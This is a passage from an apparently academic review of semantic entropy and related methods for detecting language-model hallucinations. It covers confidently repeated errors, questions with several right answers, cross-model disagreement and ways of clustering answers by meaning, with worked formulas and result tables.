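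In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with milder preambles, including ordinary requests for help that human raters judged neutral. Even an instruction to be truthful led Llama 3.1 8B to change its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times, depending on the model, dataset and preamble.

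The table gives the share of these errors that fell on the certain side of the threshold, for four of the models and the ordinary preambles:

| Model | TriviaQA, first-token probability | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, first-token probability | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 11% | 40% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 22% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
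| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 27% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 25% | 21% | 29% | 24% |

Semantic entropy missed fewer errors than first-token probability for three of the four models, but it still missed between a tenth and a third of them. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of preambles on Natural Questions, the errors that had high certainty under semantic entropy overlapped by 13% to 27%, depending on the model. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 4% to 10%, so at least some of the high-certainty errors are systematic.

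Six matching answers are imperfect evidence that a model knows the answer, so Simhi and colleagues tested for knowledge another way. They computed the average difference between a model's hidden states on right and wrong answers, and added it to the hidden states while the model was answering. On TriviaQA this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model knew, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had failed six times. The gap between these correction rates supports their way of sorting questions, although most errors of both kinds remained.

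In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Mistral 7B gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones on TriviaQA after the school-project preamble. About 20% of the wrong answers, or 138, had a first-token probability above the threshold. If at least half the right answers did too, at most about 1.4% of the high-certainty answers were wrong. High certainty was still a good sign that an answer was right in this test, but a detector using that threshold would have missed all 138 errors. The test included only questions that the model had already answered correctly six times, so it cannot show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

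Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. Simhi and colleagues print six high-certainty examples, and at least two of the answers are defensible. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma 2 9B Instruct first said June Lockhart and then Molly Parker. Lockhart played her in the original series and Parker in the 2018 remake. When asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma 2 9B changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", the term ecologists use for that number.

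*HACK* checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found only one that exact matching had marked too harshly. But such grading mistakes are probably more common among high-certainty cases, because a model is more likely to be confident in a right answer that was marked wrong than in a real error.

Models can also repeat an error without any change to the preamble. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B Instruct on SQuAD. For about 12% of the wrong answers, all ten samples were identical, so no clustering method could separate them.

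A detector can miss these errors and still have a good AUROC. Suppose that 12% of wrong answers and 80% of right answers have a semantic entropy of zero, and that every other wrong answer scores higher than every right one. The AUROC is 0.93, but any threshold low enough to catch the 12% also flags every right answer. Chen and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the share of errors a detector catches when it flags fewer than one right answer in a thousand.

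### Disagreement without error

A model that knows several right answers to a question may give a different one each time. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, contrast two medical questions. Only one hormone, insulin, answers the question of what people with type 1 diabetes lack, but several drugs treat type 2 diabetes. They describe the right answers to a question by a distribution $p^*$ over meanings and the model's answers by a distribution $p$, and write

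$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here the aleatoric part is the spread of the true answers, and the epistemic part is the distance between the model's distribution and the true one. Aichberger and colleagues had used "aleatoric" for the spread of the model's own answers.

If a question has one right answer $y^*$, then $H(p^*)$ is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p(y^*)$. Tomov and colleagues proved two results for this case. The first is that high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if there are three possible meanings with an entropy of 0.90 nats, no meaning, including the right answer, can have a probability above about 0.64, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.44 nats.

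Low entropy carries a weaker guarantee, because a model can be sure of the wrong answer. Suppose that the entropy $H(p)$ is no greater than $\delta$, and that the most likely meaning must then have a probability of at least $\gamma$. If that meaning is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most $1-\gamma$, so the model's loss on the question is at least $-\ln(1-\gamma)$. A model with a low average loss $\bar L$ cannot make many such errors:

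$$P(\text{most likely meaning wrong} \mid H(p) \le \delta) \le \frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\; P(H(p) \le \delta)}.$$

For an entropy of at most 0.33, $\gamma$ is about 0.9. If 80% of questions have entropy that low and the average loss is 0.5, the model can be confidently wrong on at most 27% of them. With an average loss of 1.5, the limit rises to 81%, which guarantees very little. Low entropy therefore provides the least assurance on subjects the model knows poorly, where a warning matters most.

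Both results depend on there being one right answer. Tomov and colleagues proved that without that assumption, no score computed from $p$ alone can determine the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly among three drugs. If the true distribution is also an even split, the model has made no error and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only one of the drugs is right, the epistemic uncertainty is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it is too.

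They tested this on two datasets of questions with several right answers, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553. To estimate the true distribution, they counted how often each answer appears with the question's key terms in Wikipedia. For the question of naming one princess in *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. They then measured how often each score put two questions in the correct order of epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is again the result of guessing. The table gives averages over six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters:

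| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Every uncertainty score did well on TriviaQA, whose questions the researchers treat as having one right answer, and much worse on the other two datasets. Sequence probability did no better than semantic entropy, so ambiguity is as much a problem for it. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores rated models as more uncertain when they were actually less so. A model that gives widely varying answers to these questions tends to know many of the right ones.

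In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues designed iterative prompting for questions with several answers. The method adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt, repeats the question and measures how far the probabilities shift. If the model has learned several right answers, seeing one of them should not shift its probabilities, but a model that is guessing may copy what is in the prompt. Tomov and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, because models often follow misleading text in a prompt even when they have learned the right answer. In their tests, the method had no clear advantage over semantic entropy.

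However, their measure of error can rank a model that is often wrong above one that is always right. Suppose one model names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time. It is always right, but its distance from the 67% and 33% split is 0.89 nats. Another model names Elsa a third of the time, Anna a sixth of the time and Olaf, a wrong answer, half the time. Its distance is only 0.69 nats, so it counts as the better model. The poor results on MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* show that spread does not track this distance, but they do not show how often a detector would pass a wrong answer or flag a right one.

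Some evidence also comes from ordinary grading. Li and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked less well for two of their three models on NQ-Open, where a question can have several valid answers. Correct answers with different meanings landed in different clusters and raised the score. For a user who would accept any of those answers, the raised score is a false alarm.

### Comparing one model with others

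If a model repeats the same false answer, other models may still disagree with it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure this from the text of the answers alone. Let $\bar s_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity between two answers from the same model, and $\bar s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between that model's answers and those of a comparison group. Then

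$$\underbrace{1 - \bar s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{1 - \bar s_{\text{own}}}_{\text{disagreement with itself}} + \underbrace{\bar s_{\text{own}} - \bar s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{extra disagreement with others}}.$$

Suppose a model always names Toronto as the capital of Canada and every model in the comparison group says Ottawa. If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise, the model's disagreement with itself is 0 and the total is 1. If the other models also say Toronto, the total is 0 and the error goes undetected. The similarity among the model's own answers cancels out of the total, which depends only on how similar those answers are to the group's.

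Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, on ten tasks including question answering, translation and summarisation. They calculated total disagreement from two samples per model, and compared it with a baseline that drew all ten samples from one model. Total disagreement was better than the baseline at ranking wrong answers above right ones. The extra disagreement between models was most useful where the model agreed with itself. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, this extra disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and the difference shrank as self-disagreement grew.

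*HACK* helps explain why this works. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions whose answers both models knew. Of all the errors the two models made, only 9% to 16% were shared. So when one model repeats an error in every sample, another model often avoids it.

This reply does not help with ambiguity. In tests by Tomov and colleagues, the score based on three models was the best on TriviaQA, at 0.86, but no better than guessing on MAQA\*. They also proved that models can disagree as much as possible while their average is exactly right. For example, if the true distribution is even across three correct drugs and each of three models always names a different one, their combined answers match that distribution, but the disagreement score is at its maximum. Hamidieh and colleagues likewise found their measure most informative on tasks with only one correct answer.

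The choice of models to compare also matters. Hamidieh and colleagues weighted their five models equally because the models were about equally capable. If a strong model is compared with weaker ones, disagreement may only show that the weaker ones are wrong. Models that learned the same misconception from similar training text will agree on it. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) warns that models can also be right or wrong together for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as a tendency to choose "A" on multiple-choice questions.

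### Training a model to vary its answers

Another reply is to change the model so that its uncertainty shows up in its samples again. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One method paired each question with several wordings of the same right answer, and the other trained the model to prefer a varied list of wordings to a repetitive one. Neither method trained the models to vary the meaning of their answers. They hoped that the models would vary only the wording of an answer they had learned, but would start giving different answers when they were guessing.

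The results were broadly in line with that. With the threshold set to leave 80% of right answers unflagged, semantic entropy missed 33.7% of the errors on NQ-Open before training on several wordings and 19.0% afterwards. On SQuAD, the share it missed fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. Sampling the original models at a higher temperature did not achieve as much. These are averages over the three models:

| Training | AUROC, three datasets | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
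|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.74 | 55% |
| Several wordings per question | 0.75 | 58% |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.75 | 66% |
| Several wordings, then preference | 0.76 | 58% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which did nothing to encourage variety, produced about half of the full procedure's gain. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell in every version except preference training alone. This complicates the comparison because a model's AUROC can rise when it makes new errors that are easy to detect, even if its old errors are no easier to detect. Preference training alone is the most convincing result because it raised AUROC about as much as training on several wordings did, without lowering accuracy.

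Users of a commercial model usually cannot retrain it this way. Li and colleagues report that semantic entropy from a fine-tuned model can also predict errors in the original model's answers, so a retrained copy might be used to detect the original's errors. Making that copy still requires access to the original model's weights.

### Whether narrowing the claim saves it

Farquhar and colleagues reply more simply that they never claimed to detect consistent errors. Their method is for confabulations, and an error that stays the same in every sample is not one. Chen and colleagues consider a more general defence, that a good uncertainty score reflects the model's confidence in an answer, whether or not the answer is true. They respond that a score showing high confidence in a false answer does not protect anyone. They add that researchers who compute AUROC against whether answers are correct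 already treat uncertainty as a guide to truth.

That answer is a fair warning to users, but it does not refute the narrower claim. A method that misses some kinds of error can still be good at detecting the kind it was designed for, provided that this limit is stated clearly, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

The narrower claim is harder to test, however. If a confabulation is an error that changes with the random seed, then confabulations have high semantic entropy almost by definition, because semantic entropy measures how much answers change with the seed. Whenever the method misses an error, its defenders can say that the error was not a confabulation. An ordinary AUROC cannot test the claim, because the labels do not separate arbitrary errors from consistent ones.

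Other parts of the claim can still fail. Right answers might vary in meaning as much as wrong ones, so semantic entropy would not separate them. Confabulations might be a small share of errors, which would make the detector accurate but of little use. Ten samples might miss variation that a hundred would reveal. Researchers could test the narrow claim by using a large, separate set of samples to label each error as arbitrary or consistent, then reporting how common each kind is and how many of each the detector catches.

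Defenders would also have to decide which details count as irrelevant. Farquhar and colleagues call an answer arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details "such as" the random seed, but their method varies only the seed. A request for help with a school project has no bearing on who wrote a song. If a model gives the right writer without that request and the wrong one with it, the error is arbitrary in the ordinary sense, even if it never changes with the seed. On that reading, many of the errors that Simhi and colleagues found are confabulations that semantic entropy misses. Defenders could restrict the definition to the seed, but the claim would then cover less than a reader would expect. Alternatively, the method could vary the preamble as well as the seed, which would test for the kind of instability that Simhi and colleagues found.

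Even when only the random seed changes between samples, whether an error counts as a confabulation may depend on settings such as temperature. Simhi and colleagues, measuring certainty by semantic entropy, found more high-certainty errors at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Fine-tuning by Li and colleagues made some repeated errors vary, so a consistent error does not prove that the model had firmly learned something false. Some of the consistent errors that Farquhar and colleagues set aside may come from a lack of knowledge, as confabulations do, and repeat because training narrowed the range of the model's answers.

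Narrowing the claim to confabulation does little about cases where samples disagree but none is wrong, because the answers that cause these false alarms are correct. To exclude these cases, Farquhar and colleagues must also limit the claim to questions with a single correct answer. Developers can choose test questions that fit this limit, but users do not always know whether their question has only one right answer.

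## Deciding when two answers mean the same thing

To measure how widely the meanings of sampled answers vary, a program must first decide which answers mean the same thing. If it splits one meaning into several clusters, the model looks more uncertain than it is, and if it merges different claims, the model looks more certain than it is. Semantic entropy therefore depends on the quality of the matching as well as on the model's answers.

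### Entailment with the question attached

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because a specific statement entails a vaguer one. "The treaty was signed in Paris" entails "The treaty was signed in France", but the second does not entail the first, since the treaty could have been signed in another French city.

The judge also receives the question, because an answer like "Paris" entails nothing on its own. The question can also make different sentences equivalent. If someone asks whether Argentina or France won a match, "Argentina won" and "France lost" are the same answer, although in another context France could have lost to a different team.

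The 2023 version uses DeBERTa, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to compare answers. Its developers fine-tuned it on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program joins the question to each answer, puts the two resulting texts in sequence, and uses DeBERTa to assign one of the three labels. It then swaps the texts and repeats the test. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if the label is entailment both times.

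Farquhar and colleagues used a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, for their main experiments. They gave it the question and two answers, asked whether the first answer entails the second, and allowed the same three labels as replies. They chose GPT-3.5 because its labels agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection of confabulations.

The greedy clustering algorithm works with either judge. If all ten answers match, the algorithm needs nine comparisons instead of the maximum of 45, because each answer after the first is checked against a single cluster.

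### How often the test is wrong

Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa against their own labels for 300 samples each from TriviaQA and CoQA. It matched those labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, though their appendix gives the CoQA figure as 95.3%.

Even a small error rate per comparison can affect many questions. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing and the test errs independently on 7.3% of comparisons. The probability that all nine comparisons are correct is 0.927⁹, or about 0.51, so nearly half of such questions would have at least one stray cluster. A single stray answer among ten raises the discrete semantic entropy from 0 to 0.33.

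Real errors seem less evenly spread than this. For CoQA, the same calculation predicts an average of at least 1.34 clusters per question even if the model's answers never differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues counted an average of only 1.27 on questions their largest model answered correctly. Many of the samples were probably identical strings, which are easy to match.

Accuracy also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, DeBERTa was right on only 61 of 100 comparisons that Kuhn and colleagues checked by hand, because many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the supplied passage. Length-normalised sequence entropy beat semantic entropy at such temperatures. A higher temperature may uncover more of a model's possible answers, but on ordinary prose it can also produce text that no test can group by meaning.

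A later audit found a similar error rate. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) used Claude 4.5 to check whether each of DeBERTa's clusters contained a single meaning and whether different clusters had different meanings, and people then reviewed Claude's judgments. The clustering was 94% accurate. In most of the errors, DeBERTa put refusals with the same meaning in different clusters, such as several wordy ways of saying that the model was not sure.

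*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) clusters answers with a prompted language model, and supports this method by citing an audit with the same accuracy and the same main error. This may well be the same audit, in which case the accuracy figure is evidence about DeBERTa, not about prompted models.

Putting refusals in separate clusters is a mistake about meaning, but correcting it can make detection worse. If the model answers that it does not know in all ten samples, perfect clustering gives an entropy of zero, the same score as a confident answer. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem when GPT-4 declined to answer questions about little-known people. They overrode the clustering and set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

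On short answers, testing for entailment can be worse than comparing strings. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that replacing exact matching of tidied-up text with a small entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. In a check of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. The check left out pairs that the model had wrongly split, so its result is not comparable with the 94% above, and a stronger entailment model might have done better. When answers are only a few words long, there are few paraphrases to merge, and wrong merges can easily outweigh the benefit.

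Entailment models can also give equivalent answers low similarity scores when one is much longer than the other. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of a short correct answer, such as "It is Paris.", and a much longer one that names the same city. The average similarity was only 0.29, and it was 0.27 for pairs of a full sentence and a bare name. Hoche and colleagues chose these pairs to be difficult, so the results are compatible with accuracy above 90% on ordinary samples. But they suggest that clustering works best when all the answers have a similar form, as they do when the prompt asks for one brief sentence.

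### Sameness depends on the purpose

People can disagree about how to cluster answers even when the judge makes no error. In the earlier example from Farquhar and colleagues, one sampled answer gives the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as 1998 and two give it as 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the strict test separates the answers and the method flags a sound answer.

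The reference answer was 1998, and the model's answer, 1 October 1998, counted as correct. The grading therefore treated the two answers as equivalent, although the clustering had separated them. Farquhar and colleagues say that the difference between the day and the year is probably irrelevant here, but that in some contexts the split would have been right. Someone settling a trivia bet needs only the year, so the entropy should be 0. A lawyer checking whether a contract expired before the launch may need the day, and then the entropy for the same samples should be 0.64. The right level of detail depends on what the user will do with the answer, a point Wang and Holmes make by starting from the user's loss.

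The same problem arises in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Calibrated?* (2026) includes the prompt it used to cluster answers to medical questions. Under this prompt, the judge must group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and must separate answers that recommend different drugs. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs in the same class, so the instructions support both grouping and separating them. If ten answers split evenly between the two drugs, the entropy is 0 if the judge groups them and 0.69 if it separates them.

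The paper concedes that clustering open-ended answers is "inherently underdetermined" and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping. This defence is fair if the judge applies the same level of detail throughout. If it merges drugs by class on one question and separates them on the next, the two scores are not comparable, yet a detector ranks questions by comparing them.

Computer code needs another standard, because changing one "<" to "<=" can break a program without altering what it appears to be about. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that entailment models put all the sampled programs in a single cluster for more than 80% of Python and SQL tasks, so semantic entropy was zero for most tasks and predicted errors little better than chance. Grouping programs by their function produced a much wider range of cluster counts and detected errors better. Both methods used the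 same entropy formula, so the improvement came from changing which programs counted as the same.

### When matching is not transitive

The greedy algorithm checks only one member of each cluster, which assumes that matching is transitive, meaning that two answers that both match a third also match each other. True equivalence is transitive, but Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that DeBERTa's matching is not, because it sometimes matches answers that are not quite equivalent. They add that the clusters might therefore depend on the order of the comparisons, though they noticed no problem when they inspected the output.

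The problem is more serious under the looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies. They returned to DeBERTa for that test and relaxed the condition because DeBERTa missed slightly more true matches than the GPT models. Two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

The looser rule repairs the BSkyB example, since "1 October 1998" entails "1998" and the two are compatible. But suppose that the model had also answered "3 March 1998". The year matches both dates, and the dates contradict each other. The result then depends on which answer the program reads first:

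| Rule | Order of the answers | Clusters | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 1998, October, March | All three together | 0 |
| Looser | October, March, 1998 | October with 1998; March alone | 0.64 |
| Strict | Any | Each answer alone | 1.10 |

In the top row, "1998" starts the cluster. October and March each match it and join, and the program never compares them with each other. In the middle row, October starts a cluster, March contradicts it and starts another, and "1998" joins October because that is the first cluster it matches. The model has given two incompatible dates in both rows, but the score is zero if the vague answer comes first.

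Comparing every pair removes the dependence on order. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, links every pair of answers that entail each other, then merges all answers connected by a chain of links. Under the looser rule, however, "1998" would link to both October and March, so all three answers would always be merged. *HEDGE* helps to prevent such merges by requiring entailment in both directions and filtering out contradictions. But even if the two dates stay apart, "1998" must still be grouped with one of them or left alone, because separate clusters cannot represent an answer that is compatible with two incompatible ones.

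### Vectors and cutoffs

A cheaper method, which Pawar and colleagues used, turns each answer into a vector, or *embedding*, and clusters answers whose cosine similarity reaches a cutoff. For two vectors $a$ and $b$, that similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between two answers' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing ten answers this way takes ten passes through the embedding model, whereas testing all 45 pairs for entailment in both directions takes 90 passes through an entailment model.

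However, general-purpose embeddings mostly capture topic and wording. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, the contradictory pairs still had an average similarity of 0.91. A cutoff of 0.9 would merge the average pair, and a much higher one would begin to split paraphrases. Their clustering could therefore miss a wrong year. Using vectors from the language model's own hidden states did not solve the problem. Pairs such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital." had an average similarity of 0.87, which Hoche and colleagues attribute to the sentences' shared ending.

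Embeddings are more useful when answers may be in different languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They used LaBSE, a cross-lingual embedding model, with a cutoff of 0.75 that native speakers had chosen. Such a model can in principle match a city's name in Latin script with the same name in Bengali script. That would help if a language model switched languages between samples, and the language models in this study often replied in English until the prompt included an instruction not to.

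Semantic entropy performed fairly consistently across languages in this test. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 77% in English and about 28% in Bengali, but the AUROC of semantic entropy changed by only about a fifth as much. This does not show that the clusters were equally good in both languages, because a cutoff of 0.75 may be stricter in one language than in another and still give a useful ranking within each.

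Combining embedding similarity with entailment can offset some of the weaknesses of each. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, multiply the two scores and take the square root, so a contradictory pair with an embedding similarity of 0.91 and an entailment score of 0.01 gets only 0.10. In their tests on a small Llama model, weighting the two equally worked best, and relying almost entirely on embeddings worked worst because it merged related answers that conflicted. They also let each answer belong partly to several groups, which consistently beat assigning it to one.

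Hoche and colleagues instead trained an embedding model for the task. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger model labelled each answer right or wrong. They assumed that two right answers to a question mean the same thing, and that a right and a wrong answer do not. If $s$ is the similarity of two answers, the training loss for a right answer $a$, another right answer $a^+$ and a wrong answer $a^-$ is

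$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,a^-) - s(a,a^+) + 0.2\big).$$

If the wrong answer has a similarity of 0.90 and the right one 0.95, the loss is 0.15, and training pushes the two similarities apart. The loss is zero once the right answer's similarity is at least 0.2 higher. The model reads the question along with each answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters.

Using this model in place of the usual method of comparing answers improved existing uncertainty scores in 120 of 126 tests. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method that didn't use the model. The gain appeared with several different formulas, which is good evidence that the usual method of comparing answers had been limiting them all.

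The training can also help decide how much detail two answers must share to count as the same. If the grader accepts both "1998" and "1 October 1998" as right, the embedding model learns to treat them as the same. But this requires labels for right and wrong answers, which semantic entropy was meant to avoid. Here the labels came from a single dataset that was excluded from the tests. Treating all right answers as the same also fails when a question has several different ones, such as a question asking for the name of a drug for type 2 diabetes. And no training pair consists of two wrong answers, although comparing wrong answers matters most when a model guesses differently each time. Hoche and colleagues report that their model still groups answers that agree, whether they are right or wrong.

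### Kernel Language Entropy

Instead of improving the clusters, a score can dispense with them and use degrees of similarity. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that clustering treats "apple" as equally distinct from "granny smith" and from "house". Their method, KLE, arranges the similarities between sampled answers in a matrix $K$, called a kernel. They scale the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to one, and then calculate its *von Neumann entropy*, a quantity from quantum mechanics:

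$$\mathrm{VNE}(K) = -\mathrm{Tr}(K \ln K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ are never negative and add up to one, so they can replace the cluster probabilities in the ordinary entropy formula.

For two answers with similarity $s$, a simple kernel is

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1+s}{2},\ \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

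If the two answers have nothing in common, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If they are equivalent, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the entropy is 0. A similarity of 0.8, which might suit "1998" and "1 October 1998", gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. Clustering would give an entropy of 0 if it grouped these answers together and 0.69 if it separated them.

The same kind of kernel removes the dependence on order. Suppose "1998" has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the two conflicting dates, and the dates have a similarity of 0 to each other. The eigenvalues are 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10, and the entropy is 0.91 whichever answer comes first.

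Nikitin and colleagues proved that semantic entropy is a special case of KLE. It results from a kernel whose entries are zero for pairs of answers in different clusters. For pairs in the same cluster, each entry is the cluster's probability divided by the number of answers in it. The nonzero eigenvalues of this kernel are the cluster probabilities. If ten answers about sotorasib split six, three and one, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90 as before.

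Their best version builds the kernel from DeBERTa's labels. Each direction of the comparison adds 1 to the link between two answers if the label is entailment, 0.5 if it is neutral and nothing if it is contradiction. A link between equivalent answers therefore has a weight of 2, and one between a full date and its year normally has 1.5. If $W$ is the matrix of these weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each answer's links, the *heat kernel* is

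$$K_t = e^{-tL}, \qquad L = D - W,$$

before rescaling. It describes how far heat placed on one answer would spread to the others in time $t$, so two answers can become similar through links they share with a third.

Nikitin and colleagues tested KLE on 12 models and five datasets. These are the AUROCs for the two largest models:

| Model and data | Semantic entropy | *P*(True) | KLE with heat kernel |
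|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, average of five datasets | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, average of five datasets | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

KLE averaged higher than semantic entropy for both models, though it scored slightly lower for Falcon on questions from Google users (0.76 against 0.78). Across all 12 models, its advantage over earlier methods was clear for instruction-tuned models but marginal for base models.

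### Nearest-neighbour entropy

*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) addresses longer answers, which tend to end up in clusters of their own. On SQuAD, the rank correlation between a question's average answer length and its number of clusters was 0.83. When all ten answers to a question are in separate clusters, discrete semantic entropy is always ln 10, so it cannot rank those questions.

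Their score, *semantic nearest neighbour entropy* (SNNE), uses the similarity $f$ between every pair of answers:

$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right).$$

The inner sum is large when answer $a_i$ has close neighbours among the samples, and the minus sign makes the uncertainty score low in that case. A smaller scale factor $\tau$ gives the nearest neighbours more influence. With two answers and $\tau = 1$, the score rises from −1.69 when their similarity is 1 to −1.47 when it is 0.5 and −1.31 when it is 0. Like KLE, SNNE reduces to discrete semantic entropy for a suitable choice of $f$.

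SNNE raised the average AUROC across five question-answering datasets from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini. The gain for Llama 2 7B was only 0.01. In the same experiments, KLE with the heat kernel scored 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.77 for Phi-3-mini, lower than discrete semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues had asked for full sentences, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answers. Very short answers may leave fewer partial similarities for KLE to use, but this cannot explain why SNNE still improved AUROC.

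### Whether graded scores still measure meanings

Semantic entropy assigns each sampled answer one meaning and takes the entropy of the probability distribution over those meanings. The eigenvalues in KLE add up to one but are not generally the probabilities of particular meanings. With the heat kernel and the default setting of $t = 0.3$, two answers that DeBERTa labels equivalent have an entropy of 0.54, not far below the 0.69 for two answers that contradict each other. Ten equivalent answers have an entropy of 0.15, so the score falls as the number of samples grows even though the meaning stays the same. This does no harm when a detector uses ten samples for every question and only needs to rank the questions. But a KLE score of 0.15 does not indicate how likely the model is to give a different answer, and the earlier bound on the error rate of a calibrated model does not apply to it.

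SNNE relies even less on meaning, because its main tests measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which scores the words two answers share in the same order. ROUGE-L gives "The capital is Paris" a score of 0.40 against "Paris" but 0.75 against "The capital is Madrid", so it rates the contradiction as more similar than the paraphrase. Semantic entropy was designed to remove this confusion between wording and meaning.

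Word overlap nevertheless worked at least as well as the alternatives. When Nguyen and colleagues compared three versions of SNNE on summaries, the prediction rejection ratio was 0.64 with word overlap, 0.57 with entailment and 0.56 with embeddings. This may be because variation in wording helps predict errors, contrary to the assumption behind semantic entropy. Or existing tests of meaning may be so unreliable on long text that counting shared words is a better guide to meaning. The grading may also have favored word overlap on the question-answering datasets, where an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the reference. This is less likely to explain the summary results, because they were graded with BERTScore, which compares word vectors and does not require exact matches.

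### What the judge has to know

If a language model can tell whether two answers mean the same thing, it might seem simpler to ask it whether an answer is true. Asking directly takes one question instead of up to 90 comparisons, and it could also catch an error that appears in every sample.

Judging whether two answers mean the same thing usually requires less knowledge than judging whether they are true. A judge can see that KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D are different mutations without knowing which one sotorasib targets. Farquhar and colleagues relied on this difference when they graded answers by giving GPT-4 the reference answer and asking whether the model's answer meant the same. This turned checking truth into another test of equivalence. When a detector is in use, there is no reference answer, so a judge needs to know the fact itself to check whether an answer is true.

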